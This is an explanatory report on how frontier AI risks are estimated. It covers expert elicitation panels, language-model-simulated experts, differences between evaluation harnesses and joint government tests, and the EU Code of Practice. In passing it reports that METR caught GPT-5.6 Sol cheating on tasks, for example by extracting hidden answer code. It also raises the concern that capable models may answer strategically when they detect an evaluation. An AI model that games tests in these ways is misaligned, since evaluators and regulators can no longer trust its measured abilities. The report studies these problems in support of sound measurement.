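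## Expert judgment as a source of numbers for AI risk

SaferAI needed 50 estimates from each expert for one ransomware scenario because nobody has records of what attackers achieve with AI models of a given ability. Benchmarks and incident reports do not supply the parameters directly, so analysts ask experts to estimate them from this evidence. Jackson and colleagues see this practice partly as a way to make up for weak tests. Because the experts rely on the same benchmarks and reports, they can interpret scarce evidence but cannot replace it.

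### Equal votes or weighted ones

Many panels follow some version of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer privately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds until they roughly agree. The IDEA protocol, which SaferAI uses, is a shorter version that does not aim for agreement. Its name stands for its four steps:

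1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and privately writes down an estimate with reasons.
2. Discuss: the experts compare estimates, clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analysts combine the second estimates mathematically.

Experts give ranges with different levels of confidence, so analysts have to convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose one expert's best guess is 40%, with 60% confidence that the truth lies between 30% and 55%. A simple way to get a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 25% to 62.5%.

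IDEA panels usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on test questions. Alongside the real questions, experts answer perhaps ten or twenty from the same field whose answers only the analysts know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and the same chance that it is above the high one. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the range between the low and high values should contain the truth about nine times in ten.

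Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. On 20 test questions, with errors split evenly between too high and too low, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 18 times scores 1. With 16 the score is about 0.6, and with 10 it is about 0.0001. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by another that rewards narrow ranges, and experts below a cut-off get no weight. Under the SSHAC procedure for earthquakes, a facilitator decides whether to discount an outlier, whereas Cooke's method bases this on the test results. Cooke's method helps only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones.

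### Two groups, one malware question

SaferAI first tried the IDEA protocol on a single parameter, the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company successfully makes and deploys malware. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told cybersecurity experts that the chance was 25% without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. They then showed the experts five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the chance of success if that task were the hardest the group's AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task, including five for discussion.

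Of the 20 people invited, seven answered to the end, and the team excluded two who had misread the question. The experts worked in two separate groups. The table shows the average final estimates of the five experts whose answers cover every task.

| Hardest task the AI model can solve | Time the fastest human team took | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
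| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest task, Group A estimated an uplift of 47 percentage points over the 25% baseline, and Group B estimated 13. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so an AI model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well.

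Discussion narrowed the disagreement within Group A, whose estimates on the fourth task ranged from 40% to 60% beforehand and from 55% to 60% afterwards. If the organizers had convened only that group, they would have seen close agreement and had little reason to doubt it. The organizers could have shared each group's arguments with the other before the final estimates. This might have brought the groups closer together but would not have shown which was right.

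The estimated uplift also depends on the rule for combining the answers. For the hardest task, the average of the five final estimates is 58%, the median is 70%, and the average of the two group averages is 55%. The corresponding uplifts are 33, 45 and 30 points.

For the later ransomware study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They worked on their own time over two rounds, with an online discussion between the rounds led by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit.

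Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were much surer of unusual views than others. This checks the experts' consistency but not their accuracy, since the whole panel could be wrong. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task linked to one parameter. A common protocol could require the facilitator to query answers like these.

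A critic of SaferAI's approach asked whether it would be better to describe an AI model to experts and ask them for the yearly risk directly. Jakub Krys, a SaferAI researcher, replied that the team had found experts do better with narrower questions, but he acknowledged that the answers must also combine reliably. If an estimate is made by multiplying ten parameters and experts overestimate each by 20%, the result is about six times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a panel that is optimistic about AI is likely to err in the same direction on all ten.

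### Forecasting an epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the total risk directly. Each participant estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI models could do in early 2026 and which safeguards were in place. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports the median expert's answers in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

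| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from bypassing safeguards, and the law requires suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

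Every participant judged the same event in the same year, so their answers are easier to compare than developers' risk ratings. But the 0.3% includes whatever chance each expert gave to AI gaining the capability in time, so it is not an estimate of the risk without that capability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will match the virologists by early 2026, and that the risk would then be 1.5%. An overall risk of 0.3% implies a risk of about 0.17% if AI does not match them, so the capability would multiply the risk by nine, rather than the five found by dividing 1.5% by 0.3%.

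The median expert also gave a higher risk if an AI model scored well on a test than if half of all non-experts could make a virus, which is odd because the second is much closer to the harm. Perhaps the experts thought that a model with top virologists' skills would also help trained biologists, whom the second assumption leaves out.

The panel underestimated the speed of AI progress. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Participants who stood by their earlier answers should then have raised their estimates for 2028.

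A later panel does not seem to have raised its estimate in the same way. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the institute received a request in August 2025. The panel's median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. This panel had different members, who may have thought the test less important. If so, the fivefold increase in the earlier study depended heavily on who was on the panel.

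The later survey also let the institute compare forecasts with a real outcome. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use the language models of summer 2025, including some whose biosecurity safeguards had been removed. Parry and colleagues asked the panel to predict how many in each group would complete all three core tasks.

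| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The virologists knew the work best but made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they underestimated how hard it is for a beginner. The groups of forecasters were small, and the researchers caution against firm conclusions from one trial. The trial also did not measure how much help the stronger AI models released since then would give.

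These panels expected AI to pass a difficult written test later than it did and to help novices in a laboratory more than it did. In a risk model that starts from benchmark scores, the first error would put the danger too far in the future. The second would make the estimated danger too large, because high scores translate into practical skill less easily than the panels expected.

### Language models in the experts' seats

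Panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried giving the experts' questions to language models. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tell one language model to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. A mediator, also a language model, summarizes the answers and reasons, and the simulated experts then revise their estimates. (Fritz is also a co-author of SaferAI's cyber report.)

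Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cyber benchmark and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the other scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. When they removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the estimates for two of the three benchmarks no longer tracked the true scores. Most of the improvement came from restoring the systems' names, so the language models relied heavily on what they already knew about those systems. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases.

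The researchers then repeated SaferAI's malware exercise with a panel simulated by GPT-5.1. Its answers differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups, A and B, differed from each other by 16.6. This shows that the simulated panel could pass for a human one, but its agreement with Group A isn't evidence of accuracy, since Group B might be right.

Agreement was weakest on quantities, and whether the simulated experts' estimates were higher or lower than the humans' depended on the language model used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower figures than SaferAI's human panel, but when Lorenz and Fritz put similar questions to Claude Opus 4.1, it gave higher estimates than the humans did for the increase in the number of attackers and attempts at high levels of AI capability. Before the simulated experts exchanged views, estimates from different specialist roles on the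 same language model differed by 2.4 points, and estimates from the same role on different language models differed by 4.8. Mediation cut the difference between roles to 0.5 points but left the difference between language models at 4.4. Agreement among five simulated experts on the same language model is therefore closer to one opinion than to five. Developers who shared a prompt but each used their own language model would still get different estimates.

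Jackson and colleagues cite research in which language models were biased towards contexts that are well represented in their training data. This bias matters less for ransomware, which companies and police forces publish a great deal about, than for a novel biological weapon or an AI system that escapes human control. Analysts have the fewest human experts and the least data for those risks, so they would be most tempted to use language models for them, even though the models' estimates are likely to be worst there.

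The method is also circular, because the AI systems that supply the estimates are closely related to those under assessment. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate the uplift from the best AI of October 2025, and had set that AI's capability level partly from the same model's score on Cybench. SaferAI had a human expert check all the resulting values for plausibility. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems may recognize that they are taking part in an evaluation and give biased or even strategic answers.

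Developers could at least avoid using their own AI models to rate the ones they develop. On the hidden-score test, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, did about as well as the leading commercial systems. An outside body could therefore run the same panel on several language models and publish the spread of results. This would not remove errors that the models all picked up from similar training data.

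### What a common protocol can and cannot fix

A standard set of questions would prevent many differences between estimates that have nothing to do with risk. In the ransomware questionnaire, one sheet gave a 30% chance that the victim pays and a payment of $550,000 if it does. Most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two, $165,000, instead of the full payment. Once Lorenz and Fritz specified which amount they wanted, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Participants in the malware exercise had asked whether the AI model could solve a task once or every time, how strong the defences were and how long the criminals had. Organizers could settle such points before the panel meets by testing their questions on a few people, or even on a language model.

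A protocol can also reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Some participants in the malware exercise felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty, so organizers could vary the order. The 25% baseline is harder to deal with because experts need a shared starting point to give comparable answers, but a wrong baseline biases every answer in the same direction. Some experts could estimate the baseline themselves before seeing it, which would show how much their answers depend on it. The rule for combining answers is the easiest to standardize, and developers should choose it before they see the estimates, because this choice alone changed the malware uplift from 30 to 45 points.

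Few experts understand both AI and a particular threat, and no protocol can change that. SaferAI's two studies together had fewer than 20 participants, and three named participants in the malware exercise later co-authored the cyber report. If every developer ran its own panel, developers would soon be asking the same people, and agreement between panels would be weaker evidence than it seemed. A single shared panel would cost less and make the reliance on the same experts obvious.

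The lack of outcomes is a deeper problem for Cooke's method. Analysts can score experts on their predictions of benchmark results or laboratory trials, but not of epidemics that have not happened. Parry and colleagues came close to testing whether such scores help. They ranked their forecasters on 12 questions about the trial and picked the best 15, ten of them superforecasters. This group's median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, against 0.3% for everyone. But the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range, so even the people who best predicted the trial disagreed widely about the risk.

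After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's estimates, their range narrowed considerably and their median fell to 0.2%. They received both at once, so the evidence and the wish to agree may each have contributed. The panel also thought that if a later trial found an increase in novices' success from 5% to 25%, the outbreak risk would only about double. Experts therefore still have to judge how much even a well-measured parameter affects the overall risk, although each new trial would give organizers another outcome on which to score their forecasts.

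## The same AI model tested in different ways

SaferAI's table of expert estimates turns an AI model's test results into parameters, so developers who share the table must also agree on how to test. In the malware exercise, Group A's estimate of an attacker's chance of success rose by 14 points if the AI model could solve the fifth Cybench task in addition to the fourth. Whether a model solves the fifth task depends partly on what the testers count as a success and on the model's harness, the software that gives it the task, runs its tools and determines what it can remember.

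### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's software ability by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It estimates this using more than 100 programming tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring cheating.

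| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

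The scoring rule changes the result. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at 8-hour tasks and ten at 16-hour tasks.

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating is failure | If discarded | If cheating is success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The time horizon is 8 hours under the first rule and 16 under the second. Under the third, the success rate is still 80% on the longest tasks, so the analyst has to extrapolate beyond the data. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves only four of the ten attempts at the longer tasks. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain the very wide interval around its 71-hour estimate.

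When a model cheats, the test doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. The first rule assumes that it never could and the third that it always could, so the true figure for honest work probably lies between them. The right figure for a risk model depends on the scenario. An attacker who wants working malware gains nothing from a model that finds the answer key, but a model that can break into its own test environment has a skill that attackers want.

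The rule also affects how models rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours. At 270 hours, it would rank ahead of both, but a fair comparison would have to count the Claude models' cheating as success too. Even a common rule might not make the comparison fair, because METR believes prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats.

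METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### One benchmark, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI model has to learn without instructions. A model scores higher when it needs fewer actions compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores.

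| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by about three points in the Provider Adapter harness. The best run there was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard one.

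The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI had described the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarize a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later also showed a large effect.

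ARC Prize now reports both results because they serve different purposes. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the developer designed for its model. A risk assessor probably needs the Provider Adapter result, since OpenAI uses these features in its own products and an attacker could use them too. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, but it puts models that rely on stored reasoning at a disadvantage. Letting each developer supply its own memory features removes that disadvantage, but the score then also reflects how well the developer engineered them.

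People can easily quote a score without saying which harness produced it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the standard harness, but almost 13 times as high in the mismatched comparison.

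### Joint tests by government institutes

In both cases, one organization tested a model in more than one way. Government institutes have also separately tested the same model and compared their results, much as the Ispra organizers did with plants. The network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

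In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4% for the US, 94.8% for the UK and 89.9% for Singapore. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the differences to how their software extracted the model's final answer and to limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so about three-fifths of its original errors came from the test set-up. The British and American scores remained 1.6 points apart, more than their stated margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points could explain.

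The same teams deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

| Institute | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions tuned to the test, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

This gap arose because the teams put different amounts of effort into getting the best performance out of the model. None of them had made a mistake, so debugging cannot close the gap. The participants responded by reporting the spread of scores across prompts. They also discussed registering test plans in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

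The second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), tested model safety in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B on its own platform with more than 6,000 translated prompts, and the participating institutes then checked the answers in their own languages. Because one institute ran every test, the exercise could not show whether a second would have got the same scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticizes the arrangement from Kenya's perspective. Kenya's team rated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test.

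### Agents, judges and broken test environments

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the two parts of this exercise.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its institute ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human raters judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and two language models also judged every run. After feedback from the second exercise, the organizers kept the language models' verdicts off the human raters' sheets to avoid influencing the raters. Depending on the language, one language model disagreed with the human raters on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. The language models were usually more lenient, though both were stricter in Mandarin. A developer that relies on a language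 model as the judge would therefore tend to report safer results than one that uses human raters. The human raters also disagreed with one another, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

In the cyber attack tests, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking puzzles. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), access to two programming tools and a temperature, or randomness setting, of 0.7. They then changed one setting at a time.

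| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode scores fell by 39%; Model F changed little |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Extra reasoning instructions in the prompt | No significant effect |
| One programming tool removed | No significant effect, since the models usually found a way round |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

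These results are more reassuring than those for Sol and Astra, but they come from two weaker models. Each solved about a tenth of Cybench or less on average, so a worse setting could not have lowered their scores much. Seah and colleagues also name Model F as the temperature-sensitive model in their list of key findings, which contradicts their own analysis, and a tester who read only that list would adjust the wrong model.

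The number of attempts matters more if the scoring rule changes. Model E solved 49% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so for 57%. These tasks all count as solved for an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success, but none would count under SaferAI's stricter rule, which requires more than nine successes in ten attempts.

Holding the settings constant also preserved the faults in the test. One Intercode task named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required the agents to download a file that the test environment could not reach, and all 20 attempts failed. A keyword search found signs of faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The models could often have worked around the faults, so these did not necessarily cause the failures. But three institutes using the same faulty environment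 would all get the same low score, and the faults may have hurt F more than E. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task is solvable and considering whether to exclude tasks with repeated faults.

The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first guidance document in July 2026. The document covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring criteria comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep logs and fix bugs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network plans to work next on agents, where agreement will be harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that each step, from a model to a whole system and then to several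 agents, adds sources of variance.

### Two rivals test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which tested for flattery of users, self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help with misuse, with some safeguards outside the model switched off. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

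OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. When one team runs the same tests on o3 and a Claude model, a difference between their results cannot come from a change of test, as it could if each company tested only its own models. But the team may know its own model better, so a rival's model might look less capable than it is. The ARC-AGI-3 case shows how much a model's score can drop when testers do not use the settings its developer recommends. Each company also chose its own tests, so when their findings differ, readers cannot tell whether the tests or the models caused the difference unless both sets of tests cover the same models.

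### What evaluators should report

Reporting standards are meant to make such differences visible. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's contribution to the network's series, calls for enough information for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use a result, including the test's purpose and method. Seah and colleagues add that evaluators should always state the number of samples and the confidence intervals. For an agent test, a full report would also need the model version, harness, tools, token limit, number of attempts and rule for handling cheating, since each can change the score.

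All three institutes documented their SQuAD2.0 prompts, which explains why their scores differ but does not reconcile them. The scores are still 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. On GSM8K, sharing code and logs revealed the cause of the gap, which closed only after Singapore corrected its result.

Readers cannot correct for differences in test set-up themselves, because there is no fixed way to convert scores from one set-up to another. Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose by 25 points, nearly tripling, when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. On a different set of games, the Provider Adapter harness raised the score of Astra at maximum effort by 36 points, a little over half its original score. Neither figure is enough to predict a third model's score in another harness from its standard score. To compare two models, a tester has to run both in the same set-up, which requires access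 to both.

Full reporting is also hardest for the most dangerous capabilities. The Canadian institute accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons or ways to bypass a model's safeguards, because publishing it could help attackers or let the questions leak into training data. Outsiders then cannot check for mistakes like the one in Singapore's GSM8K software. An independent tester with confidential access could, but the developer may attach conditions. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

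## Laws that require risk assessment, and the reference scenarios commissioned by the European Union

METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol only on terms that OpenAI accepted. The European Union, California and New York, by contrast, legally require frontier developers to report on the risks of their AI models. None of the three prescribes a method for estimating those risks. The EU has come closest, because its regulator has hired contractors to write scenarios, risk models and thresholds.

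### What the EU's Code of Practice leaves open

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that stem from those capabilities. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's chapter on safety and security, along with a statement from the independent experts who led its drafting. The experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and the experts warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years.

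Signatories to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large-scale cyber attacks, loss of human control over an AI model, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other risks. This should make the risks that developers assess more uniform, since none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's own policy concerns cyber attacks. The Code is less specific about the later steps.

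| Step | What a signatory must do | What the signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Write "appropriate" scenarios for each risk | How many, and in how much detail |
| Risk model | Use at least a "state-of-the-art" method that builds on the scenarios | The method, its structure and its parameters |
| Estimate | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use words, a matrix or a probability distribution |
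| Acceptance | Set measurable tiers of capability and add a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |

The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", although Jackson and colleagues complained that the Code does not define the term. This definition does not help a developer choose between SaferAI's six steps, a larger Bayesian network and a table of risk bands. Signatories may rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk management standards were written for narrow systems and that there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk. The EU has no AI equivalent of the engineering standard to which the American nuclear regulator could refer plant owners.

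Signatories can therefore report estimates in forms that cannot be compared. One may call a risk "moderate", which the Code gives as an acceptable example, while another may report a 1–5% chance of €10–50 million in damage. The second estimate implies an expected loss of €100,000 to €2.5 million, a 25-fold range, and "moderate" could mean a loss inside or outside it.

The Code requires signatories to make their test results reproducible, but not the risk estimates based on them. Testers must also draw out an AI model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, and match the tools and software that users are expected to have. For GPT-6 Astra, that rule would favour the ARC-AGI-3 result with OpenAI's memory features over the result in the standard harness.

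A signatory to the Code may release an AI model only after judging its risks acceptable. The risk tiers used in that judgment must be based on capabilities, but including risk estimates in them is optional, so two developers could estimate the same risk and still reach different verdicts. Their verdicts could also differ because they set different safety margins. Suppose both place a tier at 50% on some benchmark, and both of their models score 40%. A developer with a margin of 5 points would treat its model as below the tier, while one with a margin of 15 points would treat its model as having reached it. The Code directs developers to consider weak testing, failing safeguards and the past accuracy of similar assessments when they set the margin, but it gives no numbers.

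The Code's drafters had good reason not to prescribe a method, since one chosen in July 2025 might already look dated. SaferAI, for example, published its cyber risk models five months later. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can still tighten them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts and will review the text at least every two years.

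The AI Office can learn far more than the public about how each developer reached its estimate. It receives an unredacted report on every covered AI model, including the developer's assumptions, the results of its risk modelling and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Developers must also be ready to justify their choice of method. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. However, the Code does not expressly require developers to report every parameter and its range, which the AI Office would need to recalculate two developers' estimates in one format.

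### Models cleared by comparison

The Code also lets a developer avoid some of this work by comparing a new AI model with an older one. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different scenario for the new model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill.
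- No known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The developer may ignore a small gain in capability that does not materially raise the risk. It then needs no independent outside testing for that risk. If the new model meets the conditions for every risk, the developer can also skip the report updates that the AI Office otherwise expects every six months for its most capable models.

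This approach avoids some of the hardest parts of a risk estimate. If the same attackers would use both models and the models would help them equally, the developer does not need to know how many attackers there are. Anthropic made a similar argument when it compared Claude Opus 5 with the earlier Claude Fable 5.

The comparison with a reference model works best within one company, because the developer must know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards in detail. To use another company's model, it also needs access to the weights, the numbers that training produces. Most reference models will therefore be a developer's own earlier ones, tested by the same team. This removes many differences in method, but it does not help a regulator compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's.

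A mistake about the reference model also affects every model compared with it. When a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Models on the market before the Code can serve as references even if they never went through its full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

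Small increases in risk could also add up if a model cleared by comparison with a reference model can become the next reference. It is unclear whether it can, because it may have skipped parts of the full assessment. This buildup would be the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum described for dynamic baselines. Comparing every new model with the last one that outsiders tested would prevent it.

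The Code's security measures also involve a comparison between companies' models, since a developer does not have to follow them for a model less capable than one anyone can download. Some developers' frameworks also contain marginal-risk clauses, which let them change their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026 and said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

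### The regulator's own scenarios

The AI Office can evaluate AI models itself rather than rely on developers' reports, and the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. To prepare for this work, the Commission put out a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

The European Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* divides the work into six lots. Five cover CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. For each, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They then build new tests that stay private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and report template. The sixth lot pays for software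 and cloud infrastructure to test AI agents.

The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €1.8 million for CBRN, €2 million for cyber attacks, €1.8 million for loss of control and €1.2 million for manipulation. That leaves about €2.3 million of the €9.08 million for the other two lots.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as the other members and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. Over three years, the six organizations are to deliver threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier AI models, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their combined budget is about €600,000 a year.

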